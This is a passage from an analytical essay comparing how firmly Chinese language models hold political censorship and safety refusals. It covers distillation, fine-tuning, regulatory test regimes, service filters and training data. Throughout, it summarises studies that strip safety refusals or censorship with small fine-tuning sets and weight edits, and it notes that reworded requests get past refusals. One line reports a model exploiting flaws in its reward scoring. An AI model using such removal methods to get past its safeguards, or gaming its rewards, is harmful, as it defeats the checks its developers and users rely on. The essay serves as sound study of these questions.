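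People have deliberately trained away both kinds of refusal. Perplexity used many more examples than FAR.AI did, but it also retrained a model about ten times as large, and it may have used far more examples than it needed. The two efforts therefore don't show which kind of refusal is harder to remove.

### What a distilled model inherits

Distillation can show whether a refusal passes from one model to another. DeepSeek made six small models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 samples from R1. When Naseh and colleagues gave them the 10,030 questions, the models censored between 0.15% and 0.30%. Most of these cases were about Tiananmen.

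One of the six, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version, mostly followed the official line when Frank questioned it in Chinese, so this result alone doesn't show that R1's political restrictions almost vanished in distillation. The language probably explains part of the difference. The counting may explain more, because Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and template-like statements, and a model that reasoned its way to the official position in its own words might not have counted. The official answers also may not have come from R1, since an ordinary Qwen model of the same size followed the official line even more often.

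The low figures probably also reflect the content of the 800,000 samples. If almost none of them concerned Chinese politics, the students had little to copy. To test how much censored material it would take for a model to learn the censorship, Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, with a few of R1's censored replies about Taiwan mixed in, then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan.

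| Censored examples added | Taiwan questions censored |
|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| 10, chosen for variety | 84.5% |
| 10, each rewritten as the same refusal | 98.5% |
| 30, chosen at random | 95.5% |

Ten examples, about 1% of the data, were enough to make the model censor most questions on the subject. A plain refusal transferred more readily than the official statements, perhaps because the refusal's wording never changed. The model's scores on mathematics and science tests barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the censorship. But the censorship spread to other Chinese subjects, and the model began to skip its reasoning on some unrelated science questions.

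Murphy and colleagues similarly found that 2% of the training data was enough to undo safety refusals. Since a small number of examples can install a political refusal or remove a safety refusal, neither is likely to be deeply fixed.

A newer experiment probably attracted more attention than it deserved. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor, describes an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco lab that used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher for a new model. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

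CTGT tested whether a version of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, would pick up Chinese censorship when DeepSeek was distilled into it. The student had no such censorship to begin with, although the headline gives the impression that distillation removed it. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the lab's own account by cgorlla, describes 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere. One pair matched the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judging models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with a sample of human scores (0.948).

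On the main political pairs, the teacher's scores differed by about 45 points between Chinese and other subjects. Every student stayed within one point of its starting model.

All the training data concerned finance, and none of it touched on subjects sensitive in China. Several readers of the post objected that this made the result obvious. cgorlla replied that the aim was to find out whether unrelated data could transfer the censorship. The question was reasonable, because in earlier work on subliminal learning, a student model acquired its teacher's preference for owls by training only on lists of numbers. But this happened between models from the same family, and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS don't share an origin, so even that research predicted CTGT's result.

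CTGT plans to repeat the test with a Chinese teacher and a student built on Qwen. There is already some evidence that students can inherit weakened safety refusals. Researchers weakened the refusals of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models, used them as teachers, and found that part of the weakness reached the students through entirely harmless data. CTGT could not have seen a similar effect because, as Albergotti notes, it didn't test prompts that might trigger general safety guidelines.

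Albergotti also argues that if censorship is so easy to remove, other guardrails must be too. The conclusion is right, but the evidence for it comes from studies like FAR.AI's, which actually removed guardrails.

### Political restrictions in models built from Qwen

A company that fine-tunes Qwen directly, instead of training another model on its outputs, starts with whatever restrictions Alibaba left in the weights. This made the news in October 2026, when Mills (2026) wrote in *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* that removing Qwen's safety training brings out a political bias that was already there.

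That may well be true. After an edit that removed Qwen3-8B's safety direction, for instance, the model still refused or evaded many political questions. But Mills gives no measurement of a Qwen model before and after someone stripped its safety refusals. The two company reports from that month don't seem to contain one either. As described in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), both companies started from Alibaba's ordinary releases and removed the political restrictions:

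| Company | Model | Censored or biased answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | 86.7% → 3.5% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 46.6% → 4.0% |

Interpretic and Hirundo both publish their modified models, so each has an interest in reporting good results, and nobody outside had replicated either company's result by 1 November. The two rows also use different questions, and Hirundo wrote its own. Interpretic describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit", without a paper or code. That is closer to activation editing than to further training. Interpretic also warns that a substantive answer isn't always correct, as Qwen3-8B's answers about Pearl Harbor showed.

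Hirundo did train its model further, and it reported an odd side effect. When the original Qwen3-Coder was told that its customer was an American defence contractor, attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs it wrote, compared with 59% for a Chinese contractor. After the extra training, this gap was no longer statistically significant. Luria, writing for Hirundo, concludes that removing the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party removed the vulnerability. I find this less convincing than the refusal figures, because extra training changes many things at once. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the modified model still wrote weaker code for the American contractor than for a neutral customer in one of the other comparisons. Hirundo had also picked the programming task, out of 11, that showed the clearest gap.

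Hirundo's later study, *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026), tested 17 decision models, which are small models that judge what a larger AI system may answer, search for or do. Eight vendors had made them from Qwen for their own purposes. Each model rated how much the requests in 496 pairs deserved to be restricted. One request in each pair was about China and the other was about a comparable subject elsewhere. For an unbiased model, the gap between the two ratings should be about zero on a 100-point scale.

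| Qwen model the vendors started from | Decision models | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | 1.3 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 11.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 | 11.4 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5 | 10.1 | 23.1 |

Sixteen of the 17 models rated requests about China at least 10 points more worthy of restriction. The gap was −0.2 points for OpenAI's equivalent model and 5.1 for Google's, so models without Chinese ancestry can show a small gap, but not usually one this large. This is the best evidence that political restrictions can survive training by people who weren't trying to remove them and presumably didn't want to keep them.

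Base Labs and StartLux Labs both started from Qwen3.5-2B, but their models scored 1.3 and 11.0. Cloudflare and vLLM Semantic Router both started from Qwen3.8-27B, and their models scored 10.1 and 23.1. The restrictions therefore depend heavily on what the vendor did next, or on the vendor's instructions to the model, which Hirundo kept in place. Leybovich attributes the bias to Qwen rather than to the vendors' data. That is probably right for most of the bias, but it can't explain differences this large between models with the same parent.

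We would also need the same scores from the unmodified Qwen models to tell how much of the gap the vendors' training removed. A decision model rates requests without answering them, so the gap is a trace of a political refusal and may not behave exactly like a refusal.

### Both kinds of refusal in one model

None of these experiments counted both political and safety refusals before and after the same untargeted training. Nor did anyone use training to target both in a single model, as *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model* did with edits to Kimi K2.5. A few partial comparisons are possible.

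The DeepSeek model that Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned is also one of the six that Naseh and colleagues tested. After distillation and before FAR.AI's fine-tuning, it refused almost every harmful request in StrongREJECT but censored only 0.15% of R1's political questions. This isn't good evidence that safety refusals are more robust, because the model began as Meta's Llama, which already refused harmful requests. Meta had no reason to train it to protect the Chinese government, so the model would have had to learn political refusals during distillation.

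Hirundo's decision models allow a better comparison because the company measured both behaviours before and after the same training. The training added a small update to the Qwen part of each model, intended to remove the restrictions on China. Leybovich reports that the gap shrank by 46–82% in the 16 models that had a clear one. The models still blocked harmful requests, and the share of safe requests wrongly blocked rose by no more than 2 points in any model. Accuracy on a public test of 110,520 requests fell by less than a point.

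So extra training can remove most of a political restriction and leave the safety behaviour alone, as the successful edit in *Refusal Steering* did on a large Qwen model. However, the update was designed to do this, and Hirundo offers it to customers. An equally careful attempt to remove the safety behaviour might have left the political restriction intact. The results also varied. The vLLM model that began with the largest gap still had a gap of 9.7 points afterwards, and the gap shrank by less than half in two of AutoTrust's 27-billion-parameter models. Leybovich suggests that AutoTrust's own additions may carry some of the bias.

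Two hobbyist projects point to a possible change between generations of Qwen. *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA* trained Qwen3.6-27B on 492 pairs of better and worse answers, half in English and half in Chinese. The model's answers about censored subjects improved considerably. On the 1989 purge of party leader Zhao Ziyang, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.80. It still refused harmful requests, but the test included only two.

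*BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* describes a similar but much less successful attempt on the next generation. Qwen3.8 passed 10 of 18 questions about censored subjects before training and 12 afterwards, while a Qwen3.6 model trained on the same data passed all 18. Qwen3.8's failures clustered in questions about Tiananmen, Zhao Ziyang and Falun Gong, on which it scored zero in every attempt before and after training. Again, the model kept refusing both safety prompts.

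This result comes closest to suggesting that Alibaba has made political restrictions harder to train away, but it rests on 18 questions and one person's recipe. Interpretic's edit supposedly removed almost all the censorship from the same model, and if that figure is right, the restriction can't be very deeply embedded. More likely, the recipe didn't suit the newer model.

Other researchers could check this fairly easily. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (November 2026) announced another retrained version of Qwen3.8-27B, this time intended to reinforce Western values, and the company published the weights, the training data and its 803 test prompts. Anyone with enough computing power could give the model a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred of R1dacted's questions before and after that training, and count how many refusals of each kind the training removed.

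## What Chinese rules demand and what developers build to comply

A company that wants to offer a chatbot in mainland China must first build political restrictions into it, even though outsiders can later train them out of the model. The company's main duties come from the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. Under Article 4, providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

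Article 4 also mandates some harm prevention. It bans content that promotes terrorism or violence, and it forbids providers from endangering other people's physical or psychological well-being. Under Article 14, a provider that finds a user doing something illegal must act, for instance by restricting or suspending the user, and report it to the authorities. This presumably applies to a user who asks for help making a bomb.

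The state mandates both kinds of refusal, so a mandate alone can't explain why one kind would be more robust. Any gap might come from how much weight regulators give each subject, how they test it, or what happens to companies that fail. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang describe the Measures as particularly concerned with the safety of information content, which at least suggests a difference in weight.

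The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A foreign company that runs the published weights of a Chinese model for customers elsewhere has no duties under them. Any state-mandated refusals those customers see probably come from what the developer did for the Chinese market.

### Thirty-one risks

Two technical documents set the pass marks that the Interim Measures lack. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), as TC260-003. The Standardization Administration of China published its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft it. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies registering a service must show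 regulators much of the material it describes.

Both documents list the same 31 risks. Sorted by the kind of harm, they divide roughly like this:

| Kind of risk | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Political control | 3 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image |
| Physical harm | 3 | Promoting terrorism, promoting violence, endangering someone's health |
| Cyberattacks | 0 | |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
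| Other prohibited content | 3 | Ethnic hatred, false information |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected work, disclosing trade secrets |
| Other personal rights | 6 | Privacy, reputation |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers | 2 | In services such as medicine or finance |

By this count, there are as many entries on politics as on physical harm. Some entries are vague enough to be classified differently, since "endangering national security" could include a cyberattack and "other content prohibited by laws" could include almost anything illegal. But none of the 31 mentions weapons or malware. The entries on terrorism and violence cover *promoting* them, as rules for a newspaper or social media site would. Instructions for making a nerve agent might be extremely dangerous without promoting terrorism or violence.

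In the older document's general provisions, TC260 did tell providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It attached no test questions to this clause, and the 2025 standard omits the clause. In the explainer *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, had already noted its removal from a draft in 2024.

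A company could satisfy the written tests for a chatbot without ever checking whether it helps with malware. This doesn't show that the Chinese government is indifferent to weapons or cyberattacks, because other laws and newer measures may deal with them. The rules are also still changing quickly. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), the law firm's July bulletin, lists new rules for human-like AI companions and an official plan to speed up work on a general AI law.

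### What a model has to pass

The 2025 standard describes three banks of test questions. Companies write the questions themselves, update the first two banks at least monthly, and draw samples from all three.

| Question bank | Minimum size | What it must cover | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2,000 | All 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of replies free of the risks |
| To be refused | 500 | 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
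| To be answered | 500 | China's political system, history and culture, among other subjects | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 17 risks are the nine kinds of discrimination and the eight risks that both documents group under "socialist core values", which include subversion, separatism, terrorism and violence. Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords covering these risks and update it at least once a week. Endangering someone's health is not one of the 17, so companies don't need keywords for it or questions about it that the model must refuse.

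These minimums favour politics only slightly. The 500 questions to be refused must include at least 60 on the three political risks and at least 40 on terrorism and violence together. In practice, politics seems to get far more attention. A Wall Street Journal report from July 2024, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, said models had to refuse 5,000 to 10,000 questions, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This is the best documented sign that regulators weight the two kinds of refusal differently, but the report is more than two years old and relied on unnamed sources, and the other half of the questions could include many about violence.

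The 95% pass mark is a direct refusal rate. According to Bit Wise, these tests don't require anyone to try to get round a refusal, so a model could pass and still answer once a user reworded the question. Under the 2025 standard, providers must also monitor for adversarial attacks, but assessors check this by reading documents and logs. A separate standard on machine-learning security sets requirements for resisting attacks and, according to Bit Wise, may partly apply to chatbots.

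The rules as written therefore give developers a strong reason to make models refuse plainly worded political questions, but a much weaker reason to make those refusals robust. Liu and colleagues' results look much like what these incentives would produce, since political refusals were common at first but mostly failed under attack.

Both documents define model-generated content as the model's own output before any other processing, so a company can't reach the tests' 90% pass mark with a service filter alone. It has to train the model, and if it then publishes the same weights, they include the restrictions.

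GB/T 45654-2025 also requires the question banks to cover every language the service supports. TC260-003 did not require this. Most audits have found Chinese models more restrictive in Chinese than in English. If companies take the new requirement seriously, that difference could shrink in models they developed after it took effect.

### From internal tests to approval

A company registers its algorithm first, and then registers its generative AI service separately. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), calls this "dual filing". *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, gives the fullest account of how it works, drawing on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Those lawyers sometimes contradicted each other, and the procedure kept changing, so the details may differ now.

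The algorithm filing is largely a formality, but for a service open to the public, the second filing is much harder. The company may hire an outside agency to assemble its keyword list and question banks and run the tests, but it almost always does this itself. Under TC260-003, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the resulting report, though one person may fill two of these roles.

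The company then submits the report, the keyword list, the test questions and its rules for labelling training data. It also creates accounts so that the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can test the model before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC had contracted this testing out. If the testers are not satisfied, the company fine-tunes the model and submits it again, sometimes several times. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor, estimates that the provincial and national reviews together take three to six months.

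Regulators seem to stay in touch with companies after a model launches, and a company must repeat its own assessment after any important update. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, report it, and correct the model, for instance through further training.

Bit Wise reports that NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells help with compliance, says provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard does. NetEase advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97% and to write 5,000 to 10,000 general test questions instead of 2,000.

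There is also a statistical reason to aim above 95%. With 300 questions, a model passes if it answers no more than 15 of them. If its true refusal rate is $r$ and each question is independent, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=0}^{15}\binom{300}{k}(1-r)^{k}\,r^{300-k}$$

This is only slightly above 50% at $r = 0.95$ but about 98% at $r = 0.97$, so a company facing repeated tests would want the higher $r$.

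By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler local registration for products that call an already filed model. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

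Companies can clearly pass, but these totals don't measure how hard it is. The CAC publishes only successes, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it just adjusts its model and tries again.

The CAC has not published what its testers ask. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would be the main concern. If the testers reword questions and press the model after it refuses, each round of fine-tuning would train the model to resist attacks on political subjects in particular. This is probably the most plausible way for the state to have made political refusals more robust than safety refusals. If the testers only read out a list, fine-tuning would mostly make the model refuse direct questions more often. Someone who has sat through one of these tests could say which method the testers use.

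### A limit on refusing

A company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. The questions the model is expected to answer must cover China's political system, national image, history and "heroic martyrs", and it may refuse at most 5% of those sampled. Its answers also mustn't harm the national image. A state-aligned answer is safe on both tests, whereas a refusal counts against the company on one and a frank answer may count against it on the other.

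The limit may therefore push developers away from refusals and towards official answers. CEIAS comes closest to supporting this hypothesis, because it links the regulations to the way Kimi and DeepSeek recite official positions, but it inferred the link from the rules and didn't test it. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave authorised rhetoric word for word when asked about the legitimacy of one-party rule. This fits the hypothesis, but the models could also have picked up the rhetoric from their training text.

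The documents show that regulators want more than refusals. TC260-003 requires providers to check user input in order to guide the model towards "positive" content, and Article 5 of the Interim Measures encourages content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting". These provisions would give developers a reason to write approved answers for a model even if there were no limit on refusals.

The timing also fits the hypothesis poorly. TC260-003 already contained the 5% limit in February 2024, and the 2025 standard kept it unchanged. Frank's tests suggested that Qwen moved from refusals to official answers between April 2025 and February 2026. If that shift was real, something other than the limit must have changed, perhaps how regulators applied it.

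The limit may also be too easy to meet to have much effect. CEIAS notes that companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves. They could choose questions their models already answer, and the models could still refuse similar questions outside the bank.

Specialised models get even more room. If a subject lies outside a model's field, the company can leave it out of the questions to be answered, but should then include it in the questions to be refused. A model built for accountants could satisfy the standard by refusing to discuss Chinese history at all. It would look heavily censored in an audit, although it would be refusing partly because history is outside its field.

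### Filters around the model

Providers also use safeguards outside the model. GB/T 45654-2025 requires them to check what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means, and to set a limit on improper inputs and suspend users who reach it. TC260-003 fixed that limit at three in a row or five in a day.

If a user kept rewording a request to get past a refusal, a chat service that strictly followed the 2024 rule would cut them off after three attempts in a row, provided it detected that the attempts were improper. It might detect political attempts sooner, because the compulsory keywords cover politics but not malware. Persistent users could then find it harder to get past refusals on politics than on malware, even if the model's own refusals were equally weak on both.

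Ablove and colleagues provide the best evidence of what these filters do. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese services in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, asking each version five times. They intercepted the traffic, which let them distinguish blocks by the service from refusals written by the model.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common place for a block |
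|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | The reply (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 | The reply (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | The reply (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | The prompt (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | The prompt (89%) |

Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek also blocked some exchanges around the web search. Kimi did this most, with 31.5% of its blocks coming after the search results arrived but before the reply began. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped earlier, after announcing what it would search for.

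The services blocked prompts far more consistently than replies. If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a prompt once, it blocked that prompt all five times. Four of the services always blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese. Services blocked their reply to a question at least once in 349 cases, but blocked it every time in only 29 of those. The difference makes sense because a prompt filter checks the same words on each attempt, while a reply filter depends on what the model happens to write.

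Reply filters also leak. A service sends its answer to the browser piece by piece, so by the time the filter blocks an answer, much of it has already reached the user's computer. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the withdrawn replies were on average nearly as long as complete ones. Baidu-Chat sent the whole reply but displayed only part of it. When a service blocked a reply after a search, it had already sent its list of links, which averaged 27 per question for Kimi. Some of the links that services returned led to Wikipedia, the New York Times and other sites blocked by the Great Firewall, China's national internet filter.

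The models' own refusals were rarer and less consistent. Ablove and colleagues list 57 across all the services, compared with more than 1,100 blocks at Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek alone. On average, a question that drew a refusal from a model did so in only about three of five attempts. State-aligned answers could be just as inconsistent. When Qwen was asked in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed, one of its five answers described the change as a normal rotation of officials. The other four acknowledged the dismissal and mentioned reports of an affair.

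Ablove and colleagues conclude that training alone is too unreliable to satisfy strictly enforced law, so companies also need filters. A refusal that appears three times in five would fall far short of 95%. But this comparison may understate how reliably the models refuse, because the filters stopped the most sensitive prompts before the models could answer them. The study mostly covers the models' responses to questions that the filters let through, and the models might have refused the Tiananmen question every time. The researchers treat this part of their evidence as anecdotal, since they set out to study filters.

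The law is also less strict in practice than on paper. Article 4 of the Interim Measures bans certain content with no allowance for mistakes, but a model can meet the standard with unsafe answers in up to 10% of the sample. Companies may be using filters to block the unsafe answers that the standard allows but the law does not.

Even so, the study gives good reason to think that some of the apparent robustness of political refusals comes from the services built around the models. Someone who asks DeepSeek's chatbot about Tiananmen five times without getting an answer could easily conclude that the model itself won't answer, when a filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model.

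Doubao's filter blocked only 14 of the 240 questions in 2025, but Doubao refused nearly all of Liu and colleagues' requests for help with political activity in China. The model itself probably wrote many of those refusals, although the tests used different questions and probably different versions of Doubao, and Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider as refusals.

### Penalties and spending

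The written penalties don't show that political failures have worse consequences for companies, though this might be why companies protect political refusals better. Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers to the penalties in existing laws on subjects such as cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws don't specify a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The article does not set different penalties for a chatbot that criticises the Party and one that explains how to build a weapon.

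Enforcement could still be uneven, but the published cases don't show it. Ablove and colleagues cite reports that in July 2023, a month before the Interim Measures took effect, regulators ordered two small AI services to stop. The services had failed to meet legal requirements for offering generative AI, which is different from giving a forbidden answer.

The larger figures are no more helpful. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that the authorities removed nearly a million pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in three months. According to Merits & Tree, the first phase of a CAC campaign had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than six million items by July 2026. Neither total separates political content from fraud, pornography or dangerous instructions. Both also include material that people made with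 AI, so they measure more than chatbot failures.

Even less information is available about what companies spend. The 2025 standard requires enough monitoring staff for the "scale of the service" but gives no number. Bit Wise says large companies probably have whole teams for content control. Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that specialised agencies now help AI companies pass the regulator's tests, so companies evidently pay for help with compliance. None of these sources gives a budget or headcount, let alone separate figures for political and safety refusals.

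Semafor, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials are also reluctant to regulate so heavily that Chinese AI falls behind. A regulator with that concern might tolerate imperfect political refusals, especially ones that fail only when a user works to get around them. Chinese companies plausibly fear a political failure more than a safety failure, but neither the penalties in the rules nor the published enforcement figures confirm this.

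## How training data and rewards put each refusal into a model

A regulator can demand political refusals, but only training puts them into a model's weights. The pretraining text may already reflect censorship and state media, whatever the developer intends, and the developer may also deliberately train the model to refuse during post-training. Outsiders can often remove behaviour added in post-training, but a slant learned from billions of words may be harder to remove because it may have no single source.

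### State media in the bulk text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on bulk text in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that newspapers published from government scripts or that appeared on Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles.

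About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this material by blocking those sites.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text, extra training on one of three collections: scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same events, or random Chinese web text. Each version then went through ordinary post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese about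 China's politics. The other two collections had weaker effects in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and about half the time for other questions. OpenAI has no Chinese regulator to satisfy, so the training text is a more likely cause than deliberate censorship. But Chinese writing might be more favourable to China for reasons other than state media. Waight and colleagues also say they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

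All of these results concern how favourable the answers were, not how often the models refused. A model may learn the official account of an event from a newspaper article, but the article contains no example of an assistant declining a request. Bulk text therefore explains state-aligned answers much better than refusals.

### The same question in two scripts

Comparing Chinese with English is imperfect because a translated question may not mean quite the same thing. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, avoided this problem by writing the same Chinese sentences in Simplified and Traditional characters. Mainland censorship affects much more of the text in Simplified characters than text in Traditional characters. They tested seven Western models on 1,147 sensitive subjects, including 500 political prisoners, and on 491 ordinary nouns for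 comparison.

In one example, ChatGPT was asked about the Uyghurs. In Simplified Chinese, it described farming, festivals and "some tense relations" with Han people, but in Traditional Chinese it described concentration camps and genocide.

Ahmed and colleagues scored the answers with a classifier they trained to tell Chinese Wikipedia from Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that must follow the mainland's censorship rules. It correctly classified 91% of news articles from state media and the New York Times. Four of the seven models gave significantly more censored-looking answers in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional. One of the four, Llama 3.2, also showed a difference on the ordinary nouns, so its result may have another cause. The two Claude models gave almost no censored-looking answers in Simplified Chinese but many in Traditional.

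The refusals fit the censorship explanation even less well. If models learned to refuse from censored text, they should refuse more in Simplified Chinese, but the seven models together refused 7,850 times in Simplified and 9,835 times in Traditional. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in Simplified. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the difference, and sexual subjects drew more refusals than any other category, so many of the refusals were not about politics. Ahmed and colleagues count a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias. That standard seems too loose, because mainland censorship doesn't readily explain extra refusals in the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

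The study excluded Chinese-built models because their developers also censor deliberately. This better isolates the effect of bulk text, but it means the study can't show how much bulk text contributes to the behaviour of DeepSeek or Qwen.

### What the language of a refusal suggests

Post-training is the most likely cause when Chinese models refuse heavily in English. The English-language web has plenty of frank writing about Chinese politics and little that would teach a model to avoid the subject. Yet the four Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 86.1% of English requests for help with lawful political activity in China.

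Training on Chinese state media evidently isn't enough to make a model refuse. Waight and colleagues found that GPT and Claude models could complete between 3% and 10% of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, so they had almost certainly seen such text in training. But the American models that Pan and Xu tested refused at most 2.8% of political questions in Chinese.

The argument isn't conclusive. Chinese developers may use a larger share of text from the mainland. DeepSeek also found that web pages in its bulk data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so a model could learn some chatbot refusals before post-training begins. Liu and colleagues say that their experiments can't identify which stage of development produced the refusals they measured. Regulation can also affect the bulk text. Pan and Xu quote a report by China's internet regulator that BaiChuan had stopped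 using "questionable data sources" during a 2025 campaign.

Restrictions that resist removal in Chinese, as Kimi K2.5's pro-government bias did, may come from the pretraining text. Waight and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, because the slant a model learned from scripted news survived ordinary post-training in English. However, the researchers did not try to remove the slant.

Deliberate training could also explain the resistance in Chinese, because a company preparing a model for mainland users would probably write most of its political training examples in that language. That resistance is therefore weaker evidence than heavy refusal in English.

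### What DeepSeek discloses about its rewards

If post-training produces most political refusals, the next question is whether the same reward model scores both political and safety refusals. DeepSeek has published more about its rewards than most companies have, but not enough to answer this.

During R1's reinforcement learning, each general question belonged to either a safety set (12,000 questions) or a helpfulness set (66,000), and only that set's reward model scored the replies. The model was therefore not penalized for unhelpfulness when it refused a safety question.

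DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round, because longer training led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. Each step in the first round used 32 questions. If the final round did the same, those 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions, many of them presumably about mathematics or code. That is a small amount of safety training for a model of R1's size, which fits the suspicion that DeepSeek put little effort into it.

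DeepSeek hasn't published the guidelines behind its "safe" and "unsafe" labels, but the 28 categories it uses to test safety are public. They are grouped under discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, and none is political. Yet R1 clearly has political restrictions, and the filter on DeepSeek's own service checks replies against local policies as well as rules on weapons. Either the guidelines cover politics and the published test omits it, or DeepSeek trained the political restrictions in some other way.

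R1 seems to have learned to censor in its final round of reinforcement learning, when the safety reward model was in use. Before that round, it learned from about 800,000 example replies. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on the same examples but without the final round, and they censored almost none of the questions that R1 did. The examples probably included very few censored replies, since even a few can be enough to teach a small model censorship.

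This evidence isn't conclusive, because a few hundred political examples might have been too small a share of the 800,000 to affect the distilled models, and R1's underlying model may have learned from them more readily than Qwen or Llama did.

If the final round was responsible, it might also explain why R1 skipped its written reasoning when it censored a question. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the safety reward model scored the reasoning as well as the answer. A reply that first recounted the events of 1989 and then refused to discuss them could still have received a low score, so training would have favoured replies with no reasoning. But training would have had the same effect on replies to dangerous requests. If R1 usually reasons before refusing those, this guess is wrong or at least incomplete.

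### One classifier for weapons and politics

Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that labels prompts and replies as safe, controversial or unsafe. Developers can use it to filter a service or to provide rewards during training. Its categories include violence (which covers making weapons), illegal acts such as hacking, and "Politically Sensitive Topics", so a single classifier judges both political and harmful content. *SingGuard* (2026) describes another classifier with a single list of risks that covers both. Its political entries include "distortion of sensitive historical events" and insults to political leaders.

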